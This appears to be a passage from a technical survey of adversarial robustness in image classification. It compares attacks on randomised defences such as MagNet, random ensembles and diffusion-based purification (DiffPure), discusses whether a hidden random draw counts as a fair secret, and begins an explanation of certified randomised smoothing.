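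where $R_j$ is the attacker's $j$-th reformer, $D_j$ a detector's measurement and $\tau_j$ its threshold. The loss $\ell$ is the one from their attack on the dropout detector. The last sum is zero once the picture passes all the attacker's detectors. Carlini and Wagner made their own detectors stricter than the defender's, rejecting 1% of ordinary pictures instead of 0.1%, so that a picture that passed them would probably pass the real ones too.

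| Dataset | Average distance needed without MagNet | Average distance needed with MagNet | Success against MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.64 | 2.25 | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 100% |

Against MagNet, the attacker had to make changes 37% larger on MNIST and 50% larger on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 changes were still small, since a distance of 0.45 is equivalent to changing every value in a picture by about 2/255. Carlini and Wagner did not tune the attack's settings and thought that doing so would reduce the distances.

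The attack did not use the weights of the defender's autoencoders or information about which one was chosen. Adversarial examples transfer between similar networks, so the attacker could use 32 autoencoders to predict what would fool the defender's 16. Carlini and Wagner do not say whether they trained the defender's autoencoders with the reward for differing, so a more varied collection might have been harder to attack. They advised anyone who relies on secret weights to test with adversarial examples made on a copy of the whole defence, because examples made on an undefended network transfer less well.

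MagNet's protection was incomplete even against attackers who did not know about it. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) reported that such attackers could get past it with an attack that keeps the sum of the absolute changes small, rather than the sum of their squares.

### When a hidden choice helps

Suppose a defender has two classifiers, A and B. For every picture, the attacker can find one change that fools A and another that fools B, but no change that fools both. Each classifier alone has a robust accuracy of 0%. If the defender chooses between them with a coin toss after receiving each picture, the attacker guesses wrongly half the time, and robust accuracy rises to 50%.

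Now suppose a change made for one classifier also fools the other with probability $t$. The attacker always succeeds on a fraction $t$ of pictures and half the time on the rest, so robust accuracy is $(1-t)/2$. It is 25% if $t$ is one half, 5% if $t$ is 0.9, and 0% if the attacker can always fool both at once.

A tester who makes adversarial examples for A and tries them on B can easily underestimate $t$, because an attacker will search directly for a change that fools both, and may find one even when examples made for A alone fail on B. Meng and Chen measured how well examples made for one of their autoencoders transferred to another, whereas Carlini and Wagner searched for changes that worked on many autoencoders at once.

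If the defender chooses at random among $M$ classifiers and no change to the input fools more than one, the attacker succeeds with probability $1/M$. Halving that probability takes twice as many classifiers, whereas a cipher needs only one more key bit, because a guess at an $n$-bit key succeeds with probability $2^{-n}$. To match a 20-bit key, which any computer can find almost at once, the defender would need about a million classifiers, no two of which share an adversarial example.

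Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, proved a general limit. Let $\eta_k$ be a classifier's adversarial risk, meaning the share of pictures it gets wrong under the best possible attack, and number the classifiers from the lowest risk to the highest. However the defender weights the random choice, its risk $\eta$ satisfies

$$\eta \geq \min_{k} \frac{\eta_k}{k}$$

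With four classifiers that each have 50% robust accuracy, the risk is at least 0.5/4, so robust accuracy can't exceed 87.5%. Reaching that limit would again require that no single change to an input fool two of the classifiers.

For two classifiers, Dbouk and Shanbhag found the exact condition. Let $p$ be the share of pictures on which the attacker can fool either classifier but never both with the same change. A random choice beats the better classifier only if

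$$p > |\eta_A - \eta_B|$$

and in that case an even choice is the best one, with risk $\tfrac{1}{2}(\eta_A + \eta_B - p)$. If the condition fails, the defender should always use the better classifier. In the example above, both risks are 1 and $p = 1-t$, which gives the same robust accuracy of $(1-t)/2$.

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, extended the condition to any number of classifiers, even infinitely many. They give an example where a random draw works like a perfect key. A picture sits at the centre of a circle whose radius is the perturbation budget, and each classifier's border is a straight line that touches the circle at a different point. The attacker can fool any one classifier by moving the picture to the point where its line touches, so each has a robust accuracy of 0%. But if the defender picks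 the line's direction at random, the attacker's chance of choosing the right point is zero.

The example depends on the exact size of the attacker's budget. If the attacker can move the picture 10% further, one change fools about 14% of the lines. In a space with thousands of dimensions, like that of real pictures, the share fooled would still be tiny, so a random draw could in principle be as strong as a key. But the example contains only one picture, and a classifier that always returned that picture's label would be just as robust without any secret.

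### The case for mixing

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, argued that a defender can always gain by choosing among classifiers at random. They studied a game in which the defender chooses a classifier that sorts pictures into two classes, and the attacker chooses how to alter each picture. The attacker incurs a penalty, weighted by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, for either the share of pictures altered or the average size of the changes.

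They first proved that this game has no equilibrium without randomness, because no classifier is the defender's best reply to the attacker's best attack on it. Their main theorem concerns any deterministic classifier $h_1$ and the defender's best reply, $h_2$, to the best attack on $h_1$. A mixture that uses $h_1$ with probability $\alpha$ and $h_2$ otherwise has a strictly lower penalised risk than $h_1$ alone if $\alpha$ is greater than both $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$. The theorem assumes that the attacker doesn't randomise.

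This theorem depends heavily on the penalty. Suppose the attacker's penalty is $\lambda = 0.1$ for each picture altered, and the defender uses $h_1$ 95% of the time. Fooling only $h_2$ raises the chance of an error by 0.05, which is less than the penalty, so a rational attacker will not do it. The mixture thus makes some attacks on $h_1$ less reliable without creating any new attacks worth making. As the penalty shrinks, the theorem holds only for smaller and smaller shares of $h_2$, and the guaranteed benefit disappears. Ordinary tests of robust accuracy have no penalty for changes within the budget.

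Pinot and colleagues left open whether the game has an equilibrium when both sides randomise. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) proved that approximate equilibria always exist. An attacker who knew the probabilities of the best possible mixture could therefore do no better, on average, than one who had to choose a random strategy in advance, so the mixture would satisfy Kerckhoffs's principle in a strong sense. The theorem does not show how robust that mixture would be.

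Pinot and colleagues tested a mixture of two networks. They gave the first ordinary adversarial training and trained the second on adversarial examples made against the first. The classifier used the first network 80% of the time. On CIFAR-10, against 100 steps of PGD on the average loss with a budget of 8/255, the mixture kept 55% accuracy, while the first network alone kept 42%.

A simpler attack would have done more damage. According to Dbouk and Shanbhag, an attacker can fool the second network on every picture. The attacker could target the adversarially trained network on the 58% of pictures where it can be fooled, and the other network on the remaining 42%. The expected error would be at least $0.58 \times 0.8 + 0.42 \times 0.2 = 54.8\%$, so the mixture's robust accuracy was at most about 45%. Dbouk and Shanbhag's condition also implies that an uneven weighting of two networks is never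 the only best one, so 80% cannot be the uniquely best weight.

### Where averaging fails

PGD missed this because it followed the average gradient, which is the usual way to attack a randomised defence. The average loss reliably indicates how often the classifier will fail when the defence chooses among many similar dropout masks, but it can be misleading when the choice is among a few very different networks.

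Suppose a picture has two pixel values and the attacker may move it a distance of at most 1. Network A makes a mistake if the first value rises by 0.9, and network B does if the second value rises by 0.9. An attacker who raises only the first value fools A and so succeeds half the time. The average gradient points equally towards both mistakes, so PGD raises each value by 0.71 and fools neither network. A tester who relied on PGD would report a robust accuracy of 100% when the true figure is 50%.

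Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, proved that PGD on the average loss can fail in this way and designed an attack called ARC to replace it. ARC takes the networks one at a time, starting with the one the defender uses most. For each network, it estimates the direction in which the smallest change to the input would alter the network's answer, then extends its current change just far enough in that direction. It keeps the new change unless the ensemble's expected accuracy goes up. For linear classifiers with two classes, if all of them classify an input correctly and some change would fool at least one, ARC is guaranteed to find such a change.

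| Classifier (CIFAR-10, 8/255) | PGD on the average loss | ARC |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of two networks built by Pinot and colleagues' method | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| Random choice among three networks trained to have different weaknesses | 43.4% | 14.9% |

The adversarially trained network in the mixture had a robust accuracy of 45.7% on its own, so mixing reduced robustness. Dbouk and Shanbhag found the same with four other network architectures and three other datasets. When they gave PGD ten random starts and kept the one with the highest average loss, the mixture's accuracy rose to 63.0%. The extra starts weakened the attack because it was maximising the wrong quantity.

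The three networks in the table's second row each resisted about 87% of the adversarial examples made for the others. If an attacker could only target one network at a time, choosing among them at random would keep accuracy at about 58%. The ARC attack reduced it to 14.9%, so some changes to a picture fooled several networks at once, even though examples made for one network seldom fooled another.

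Some newer theory still assumes that models fail largely independently. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) studies collections of models that perform about equally well and argues that varied models are less vulnerable to an attack made for one of them. Its theorems about ensembles concern a majority vote rather than a random choice of model, and they assume that the models' failures are independent or only weakly correlated. That assumption is hard to defend when an attacker searches for changes that fool many models at once.

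### When a vote does as well

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved that, with two classes, a defender never needs the randomness. Suppose the classes are "cat" and "dog", and a randomised classifier answers "cat" for picture $x$ with probability $h(x)$. Fixing a threshold $\alpha$ and answering "cat" whenever $h(x) > \alpha$ gives a deterministic classifier. Drawing a new threshold uniformly between 0 and 1 for each picture would reproduce the randomised classifier exactly. For example, if $h(x) = 0.7$, 70% of thresholds lead to "cat".

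An attacker who wants a dog to pass as a cat should make $h(x)$ as large as possible, whatever the threshold is, so keeping the threshold secret gives no protection. The randomised classifier's risk is at least the average risk of the threshold classifiers, so at least one threshold classifier does as well or better.

In the example of classifiers A and B, the threshold rules are "answer cat if either does" and "answer cat if both do". Under the "either" rule, an attacker can disguise any dog by fooling one classifier, but can't disguise a cat, because that would mean fooling both. If half the pictures show cats, the rule's robust accuracy is 50%, the same as with the coin toss. If 60% show cats, the rule's robust accuracy is 60%, while the coin toss still gives 50%.

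This is consistent with the benefit of tossing a coin between A and B. The coin toss beats either classifier used alone, but under the theorem the defender can combine their answers into a new classifier, which has to run both networks on every picture. The result is also consistent with Pinot and colleagues' theorem, because their attacker is penalised for each change and Gnecco Heredia and colleagues' attacker is not.

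The guarantee does not extend to three or more classes. Suppose a cat, a dog and a fox are equally common, and the attacker can alter any two of them into the same ambiguous picture, but not all three. A deterministic classifier has to give each ambiguous picture one label, so it can't protect both animals that share a picture. It therefore protects at most one animal in three. A classifier that picks one of the two possible labels with equal probability is right half the time, whichever picture the attacker submits.

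CIFAR-10 has ten classes and ImageNet has 1,000, so a randomised classifier could in principle outperform even the best deterministic one against attacks on these datasets. Most earlier theory covered only two classes, but Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues have begun to study the multiclass case with graph theory in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (2025).

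So far, the measured gains are modest. In their 2023 paper, Dbouk and Shanbhag trained networks one after another, each on adversarial examples made against the whole random ensemble, so that each network stayed robust on its own. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, a random choice among four such networks kept 52.1% accuracy against ARC, compared with 48.7% for a single adversarially trained network. Four networks as robust as that single one could reach about 87% if they shared no adversarial examples, so the four evidently still shared most of them. A deterministic ensemble that averaged four networks' outputs also kept 52.1% and had slightly higher clean accuracy, but it needed four times as much computation for each picture.

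## Diffusion models that clean the image

After dropout, random transformations and random choices of network had disappointed, the most promising randomised defence used a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to clean each picture before an ordinary classifier labelled it. In 2022 its inventors reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. Other researchers later computed the gradients more accurately and measured between 42% and 47%. When they also told the attacker which random values the defence would draw, the robust accuracy of similar versions was only 17% to 24%. The most appropriate figure depends on whether a defender may count a fresh random draw as a secret.

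### Adding noise and removing it

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) named the defence DiffPure in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. A diffusion model learns to predict the noise in a noisy picture. It generates a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time, typically over 1,000 steps. DiffPure starts from the submitted picture instead and uses only some of those steps.

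The defence first adds noise to the picture $x$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;z$$

Here $z$ contains one random number from a bell curve for every pixel value, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level $t$ rises. For CIFAR-10, DiffPure stops adding noise at level 100 of 1,000. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) measured the distance between the noisy picture and the original at about 9, which is equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 41/255. That is five times the attacker's usual budget, so the noise should hide the attacker's pattern while leaving the object recognisable.

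The defence then runs the diffusion model's reverse process from level 100 down to 0. Each step computes

$$x_{t-1} = a_t\,x_t - b_t\,\hat z(x_t,t) + \sigma_t z_t$$

where $\hat z$ is the network's estimate of the noise in the picture, $a_t = 1/\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ and $b_t = a_t(1-\alpha_t)/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$. Each $\alpha_t$ is a number slightly below 1, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of these numbers up to level $t$. The step removes some of the estimated noise and adds a little fresh noise, $\sigma_t z_t$. After the last step, the classifier labels the cleaned picture. It needs no retraining, but the cleaning takes so long that Nie and colleagues ruled out real-time use.

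The random draw has two parts, the forward noise $z$ and the reverse noise $z_t$ at each step. This version is called DDPM. A variant called DDIM omits the reverse noise. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, so one DDPM cleaning of about 100 steps uses about 310,000 random numbers. The attacker in a white-box test knows their distribution but not their values.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) found in *ADBM* that adding more forward noise steadily raised robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy.

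### Re-tests with better gradients

To compute the gradient, an attacker has to trace the effect of each pixel value through all the reverse steps. The usual method stores the intermediate results of every step, which quickly exceed a graphics processor's memory. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which estimates the gradient by solving a second equation backwards instead of storing those results. With these gradients, AutoAttack reduced DiffPure's accuracy from 89.02% to 70.64%.

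Lee and Kim questioned this way of testing in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023). They recommended PGD with exact gradients, averaged over random draws, and estimated DiffPure's robust accuracy at 46.84%. Li and colleagues confirmed the drop using gradient checkpointing, which stores only the image at each step and recomputes the rest when the backward pass reaches that step. This gives the exact gradient but takes more computing time.

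Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, also used checkpointing. Their attack took 100 steps and averaged over 20 draws at each. They then saved the altered pictures and classified them again with new noise, either after one cleaning or by averaging the classifier's scores over 50 cleanings.

| Test of DiffPure (CIFAR-10, 8/255) | Gradients | Accuracy left |
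|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | Estimated by the adjoint method | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | Exact | 46.84% |
| Li and colleagues, 2024 | Exact | 45.83% |
| Du and colleagues, 2026, one cleaning | Exact | 45.69% |
| Du and colleagues, 2026, average of 50 cleanings | Exact | 42.75% |

The tests used different samples of pictures and somewhat different versions of the defence, so differences of a few points between their results mean little. The result of a single cleaning can also vary. When Du and colleagues repeated a test three times on the same 60 pictures, robust accuracy ranged from 48.33% to 58.33%.

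A crude substitute that treats the cleaning as if it changed nothing defeated PixelDefend but fails against DiffPure. Du and colleagues found that DiffPure kept 80.39% accuracy against it, even with averaging. A tester using this standard method would have thought DiffPure nearly unbreakable.

Kang, Song and Li (2023) changed the attacker's objective in *DiffAttack*. They added a loss that disturbs the intermediate pictures of the reverse process as well as the final answer, and reported 46.88% accuracy. When Du and colleagues reran the published code and classified the resulting pictures again, accuracy was 55.49% with one cleaning and 61.57% with the average of 50. They warn that testers can overstate an attack's success if they count a picture as misclassified as soon as one random cleaning fails during the attack, because that failure may be due to chance.

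Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argue that averaging gradients over random draws weakens the attack. Some draws may require one change to the picture and others a conflicting change, so the average gradient suits neither group. PGD had the same difficulty with mixtures of very different networks. Their attack concentrates on draws that it can fool together and tests each picture on several draws. They report that DiffHammer works within 10 to 30 iterations and does better than other attacks.

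Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, blame the high early figures on inaccurate gradients and on tests that clean each picture only once. They also argue that the attack corrupts the diffusion model, so that the "cleaned" picture already resembles the wrong class. One of their attacks makes smooth, low-frequency changes, which a denoiser tends to leave in place. *TARO* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, reports that this attack reduced a version of DiffPure to 0.0%. But the attack limits changes using a measure of how different the picture looks to people, rather than a cap on each pixel's change, so the result does not replace the figures at 8/255.

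Hiding the cleaning model would not help much. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) prepared adversarial images against one public diffusion model and submitted them to classifiers protected by other cleaning methods, including filters, compression and other diffusion models. The attacker knew the classifier but not the cleaning method. With a perturbation budget of only 4/255, the attack succeeded 80.4% of the time on average.

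### Giving the attacker the noise

All these attackers had to guess the random draw. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured how much that mattered by revealing the noise to the attacker in stages. They used their own DDPM version of DiffPure, with a smaller diffusion network than the original, and attacked 1,024 CIFAR-10 pictures with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. When some of the noise was unknown, the attacker averaged over ten draws.

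| Noise the attacker knows | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None | 47.27% |
| Forward noise only | 45.41% |
| Reverse noise only | 35.25% |
| Both | 16.80% |

The last row is a fixed-draw test, in which attacker and defender use the same known noise. Revealing only the forward noise lowered DiffPure's robustness by less than two percentage points, because the reverse noise still made the result unpredictable. The DDIM version has no reverse noise, and it lost almost all its robustness once the attacker knew the forward noise. The original explanation of DiffPure had emphasised the forward noise, which was supposed to remove the attacker's changes.

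Liu and Wei cite the 16.8% figure when discussing tests of DiffPure. The number is correct, but it is for the smaller DDPM version. Under the same attack with unknown noise, the original DiffPure kept 55.96%, or 48.93% when Liu and colleagues used 200 steps and 20 draws per step.

In their own fixed-draw tests, Liu and Wei reset the random number generator so that each picture was cleaned with the same noise in the attack and in the final test.

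| Dataset and budget | Without an attack | Unknown draw, one sample per step | Unknown draw, averaged over 15 | Known draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 86.0% | 71.9% | 59.3% | 23.7% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 67.2% | 63.7% | 59.0% | 29.5% |

The CIFAR-10 attacks used exact gradients and took ten days on one graphics processor. Exact gradients would have taken too long on ImageNet, so Liu and Wei used the crude substitute gradient there, and their ImageNet accuracy figures are probably much too high as a result. Du and colleagues later attacked DiffPure on 100 ImageNet pictures with exact gradients, the same budget and the same type of classifier. Their attacker didn't know the random draw, but accuracy still fell to 24%, which is lower than Liu and Wei measured with an attacker who did know it.

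### What the secret draw contributes

Liu and Wei split a defence's measured robustness into two parts:

$$\text{Robust}[f] = \text{Robust}[f_{r_{\text{test}}}] + \text{Residual}[r_{\text{test}}, r_{\text{attack}}]$$

The first part is the accuracy that remains when the attacker knows the draw $r_{\text{test}}$. The second is the accuracy the defence gains because the attacker had to use other draws, $r_{\text{attack}}$. For CIFAR-10 with averaging, the total of 59.3% splits into 23.7% and 35.6%. The equation is true by definition, since the second part is the total minus the first, but Liu and Wei also tried to explain the size of each part.

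For the second part, they treat EOT as a transfer attack. The attacker prepares a picture against the average of many versions of the classifier, then submits it to a single version that was not among them. They compared the attacker's change to the picture with the best change they could find for the version used in the test. Two changes have a correlation of 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. Changes prepared for two different versions had an average correlation of 0.08, and averaging over many versions raised this to 0.17.

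Their geometric model shows why the correlation matters. For a fixed draw, they assume that one direction leads to a mistake and that only the distance travelled in that direction counts. An attack with budget $\epsilon$ and correlation $\rho$ travels $\rho\epsilon$ in that direction, so it succeeds if

$$\rho\,\epsilon > \gamma$$

where $\gamma$ is the distance to the classifier's border. If the border lies at 40% of the budget, an attack with a correlation of 0.5 succeeds and one with a correlation of 0.3 fails. In their experiments, the residual did shrink as the correlation rose, though none of the attacks with an unknown draw had a correlation above about 0.2.

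A correlation of 0.17 is small, but two random directions among 3,072 pixel values typically have a correlation of only about 0.02, so the draws do share some weaknesses. More averaging would help the attacker only up to a point. If the best directions for any two draws have a correlation of 0.08, even a perfect average over all draws has a correlation of only about $\sqrt{0.08} = 0.28$ with each of them, so no single direction is close to the best one for every draw.

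Some of the second part comes from poor attacks, which more steps or better gradients can fix. The rest comes from the attacker not knowing the random draw, and would remain even if the attack were perfect. Liu and Wei call all of it gradient masking, but the term fits only the first kind, because there the attacker missed a change to the picture that could have been found.

Their attack settings probably inflate the first of these. Each of the 40 steps moved a pixel value by a thirtieth of the budget, so a value could move at most one and a third times the budget, even if every step went the same way. Noisy gradients make many steps cancel out. The altered pictures were at an average distance of 1.08 from the originals, or 1.19 with averaging. Random noise within the same budget gives 1.00, and pushing every pixel value to the limit gives 1.74. The attacks with an unknown draw therefore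 left much of the budget unused.

Hiding the noise appears to protect less accuracy against stronger attacks. When Liu and colleagues attacked their DDPM version with 200 steps and 20 draws per step, its accuracy fell from 47.27% to 41.02%. Du and colleagues reduced the accuracy of another DDPM version to 40.20% with one cleaning. Accuracy was 16.80% when the attacker knew all the noise, so hiding the draw added about 24 percentage points under the stronger attacks, not the 36 or 48 that Liu and Wei's figures imply. A still better attack could narrow this gap further, but the 16.80% could fall too.

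### Why some protection survives

Liu and Wei found that cleaning moves an altered picture further from the original instead of closer to it. On CIFAR-10, the average distance from the original rose from 1.08 before cleaning to 3.64 afterwards. Different random draws also produced quite different cleaned versions of the same picture.

With the draw fixed, however, pictures that started close together ended up even closer. Liu and Wei took random points around a picture at an average distance of 1.00 and found that cleaning reduced this distance to 0.24. They define the compression rate of a small change $\eta$ as

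$$\text{CR} = \frac{\lVert f_r(x+\eta)-f_r(x)\rVert}{\lVert \eta \rVert}$$

where $f_r$ is the cleaning process with the draw $r$. At a rate of 0.23, a change of 8/255 reaches the classifier as a change of less than 2/255. The cleaned picture may be far from the original, but it keeps its label as long as the classifier can tolerate what is left of the attacker's change.

They used this idea to predict robustness without attacking the whole defence. They first measured the compression rate with random noise. Then, for each cleaned picture, they found the smallest change that fooled the classifier on its own. Any picture for which this change was larger than the compressed budget should survive.

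| Cleaning process at noise level 100 | Compression rate | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy, known draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 0.231 | 26.0% | 23.7% |
| Reverse process only, no forward noise | 0.195 | 40.9% | 34.9% |
| DDIM | 0.281 | 10.6% | 10.9% |

The predictions are good, though somewhat high for the first two. Some changes shrink less than others, and an attacker does not choose changes at random. Liu and Wei traced most of the compression to the reverse process, which pulls pictures towards the region where natural pictures lie. This process strongly shrinks changes that make a picture look unnatural but largely preserves those that turn one natural picture into another, which may help explain why smooth, natural-looking changes work so well against diffusion models.

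The protection from compression does not depend on a random draw, and the defender can increase it. Raising the DDPM noise level from 100 to 150 increased accuracy from 23.7% to 35.3% when the attacker knew the draw. Liu and colleagues instead trained the diffusion model on adversarial changes. This raised the accuracy of their DDPM version from 47.27% to 51.46% when the attacker did not know the noise, and it also improved accuracy with a fixed draw.

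Deterministic cleaning methods, which leave the attacker no random draw to guess, give some independent support. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) put deterministic image compressors in front of ImageNet classifiers and attacked them with full knowledge of the design. A compressor that fills in realistic detail kept 39.0% accuracy at 4/255, compared with 26.7% for the same compressor with less realistic output. However, most of the attacks took only ten steps, so stronger attacks may lower these figures.

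### The experiment that pointed the other way

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues had already made DiffPure repeatable in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023), and they reached a very different conclusion, that most of its robustness came from the denoising and not from the randomness. They reset the seed so that the defence added the same noise every time, and attacked it with AutoAttack's version of PGD. The fixed version kept 67% accuracy and the original kept 88%. A version that alternated between two seeds kept 83%, and one that cycled through three did as well as the original.

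Their attack on the original was evidently very weak. It left accuracy at 88%, barely below DiffPure's clean accuracy of about 89%, whereas Nie and colleagues' own test had already lowered it to 70.64%. The claim that the fixed version kept 76% of the original's robustness therefore uses a failed attack as its baseline.

The versions with two and three seeds confirm this. If the attacker prepares each picture for one of three seeds and the defence uses another, the worst outcome for the attacker is that the attack does nothing and accuracy is about 89%. When the seeds match, accuracy is 67%. The average over the three seeds is then about 82%, so the true robust accuracy could not have been 88%. The same calculation gives at most 78% for two seeds, where Lucas and colleagues measured 83%. Guessing the seed would have been a stronger attack than the one they used.

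It is also unclear whether the attacker knew all the noise. Lucas and colleagues say they fixed the initial noise, which they describe as DiffPure's only random component, but the reverse process normally adds noise too. If that part stayed random, their experiment resembles Liu and colleagues' experiment, where revealing only the forward noise made little difference. Either way, the later fixed-draw tests with exact gradients are better evidence. Accuracy under attack in those tests was 17% to 24% on CIFAR-10, which is much lower than 67% but shows that the denoising gives some protection by itself.

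### Whether the draw is a fair secret

Researchers have defended three answers. According to the first, a fresh draw of noise is a legitimate secret because the attacker cannot know it in advance. Liu and colleagues supported this view with an attacker who has to fool 128 known sets of noise at once. The average attack direction raised the loss much less than a direction prepared for the actual noise, and they concluded that no single direction works for all draws. But the test measured the loss only along a direction found in one step, on 128 pictures, so it does not rule out that a longer search would find a change that fools most of the draws.

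This first view agrees with Kerckhoffs's principle, which lets a defender hide the values drawn for the next picture as long as their distribution is public. The defender has to draw the noise unpredictably, after the attacker has submitted the picture. For an attacker with one attempt, the relevant figure is the lowest accuracy that any attack has reached without knowing the draw, which for DiffPure is in the low to mid forties. Keeping the draw secret helps much less if the attacker can submit the same picture again, as Lucas and colleagues showed for another defence.

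The second answer is that only the fixed-draw figure shows real protection. Liu and Wei call it the "bona fide" robustness, and Liu and colleagues call the usual test an incomplete white-box test. Kerckhoffs's principle does not require a fixed-draw test, because it allows the defender to keep the key secret, and even a good cipher would fail completely if the enemy had the key. A fixed-draw test is still right if the seed might leak or if the defence reuses the same noise.

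Fixing the random draw is also a good way to find out where the robustness comes from, because the attacker no longer has to average over draws. An attacker who knows the draw can always do at least as well as one who doesn't, so the true accuracy with a fixed draw is a lower bound on the true accuracy with a hidden draw. The measured accuracy is not guaranteed to be a lower bound, because the attack used in the fixed-draw test may be too weak.

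Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, gave the third answer before DiffPure existed. They argued that testers should attack the averaged classifier

$$F(x) = \mathbb{E}_r\big[f(T_r(x))\big]$$

where $T_r$ is the random cleaning and $f$ gives the classifier's scores. Although each cleaning is random, $F$ is deterministic, and anyone can approximate it by averaging over enough draws. Earlier tests had used one draw or between 10 and 30. Hill and colleagues found many pictures whose label changed from test to test with about 10 draws but stayed correct with about 150. With too few draws, a tester may mistake bad luck for a successful attack.

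The averaged classifier easily satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle because its security does not depend on hiding anything. With enough draws, knowing the particular noise gives the attacker almost no advantage. This holds only if the defender uses the average. If the deployed classifier cleans each picture once, an unlucky draw can cause an error that an attacker can exploit, and testing the average does not measure the deployed classifier's robustness.

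Averaging 50 draws takes 50 times as much computation as using one. In Du and colleagues' tests of DiffPure, averaging raised clean accuracy from 89.00% to 93.33% but lowered robust accuracy from 45.69% to 42.75%. Against weaker attacks, it raised robust accuracy. The average follows the majority of draws, so averaging helps the defender when most draws give the right answer and the attacker when most don't.

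The 42.75% also gives reason to doubt that the fixed-draw figure includes all the protection that doesn't depend on secrecy. Almost nothing about the averaged classifier is secret, yet it did much better than a single cleaning with known noise. In the same tests, the averaged DDPM version kept 35.29%, also well above the fixed-draw results for similar versions. An attacker has to change the answers for most draws at once, which is harder than changing one, even if the attacker can inspect every draw.

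Hill and colleagues' own defence shows the risk of trusting such figures too soon. It cleaned pictures with an energy-based model, a network that gives natural-looking pictures a low score called energy. The cleaning took 1,500 small steps towards lower energy, each with some random noise. Hill and colleagues tested the averaged classifier with the crude substitute gradient and reported 54.90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. In 2026, Hill and two other researchers retrained the model with smoother units so that they could compute exact gradients. This version had 49.80% accuracy against an attack using the substitute gradient, but 6.08% against one using the exact gradient.

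## Randomised smoothing

An averaged classifier has no secret random draw for the attacker to guess, but Hill and colleagues still had to measure its robustness by attacking it. Randomised smoothing also combines a classifier's answers on many noisy copies of a picture. Unlike the other randomised defences, it has a proof that no change smaller than a computed size can alter the combined answer, however the attacker finds it.

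### A vote with a certificate

Other researchers had proposed the method and proved weaker guarantees for it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved one that nobody can improve without knowing more about the classifier. They start from any classifier $f$, called the base classifier, and use it to define a smoothed classifier $g$:

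$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\ \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

The noise $\varepsilon$ changes each pixel value by an independent random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. $g$ returns the class that $f$ returns most often for the noisy copies.

Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most common class and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. Then $g$ gives the same answer for every picture whose distance from $x$ is less than

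$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Distance here means L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, which range from 0 to 1. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.5) = 0$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) = 1.28$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1) = -1.28$.

Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the base classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat" and the other 10% "dog". The radius is then $0.25 \times 2.56 = 0.64$, and the smoothed classifier still outputs "cat" after any smaller change to the input. If the other 10% were split evenly between "dog" and "fox", the radius would be 0.73.

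On CIFAR-10, the usual budget of 8/255 per value allows a distance of up to $\sqrt{3072} \times 8/255 = 1.74$. A radius of 0.64 covers only about 3/255 per value if the attacker changes every value equally, but it also covers some changes that the usual budget forbids, such as altering a single value by 160/255. To certify the full 1.74 with $\sigma = 0.5$, the base classifier would have to give the same answer for about 99.97% of the noisy copies.

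### Why the radius holds

The noisy copies of a picture form a cloud of points around it. When the attacker changes the picture, the whole cloud shifts with it, while the base classifier stays the same. The vote changes only if enough of the shifted cloud lands where the base classifier assigns a different label.

Cohen and colleagues look for the worst possible base classifier, which labels 90% of the original cloud "cat" but as little of the shifted cloud "cat" as possible. It should therefore output "dog" where the shifted cloud is densest relative to the original. For normal noise, this relative density depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of the shift, so the worst classifier has a straight border at right angles to the shift, with "cat" on the near side and "dog" on the far side.

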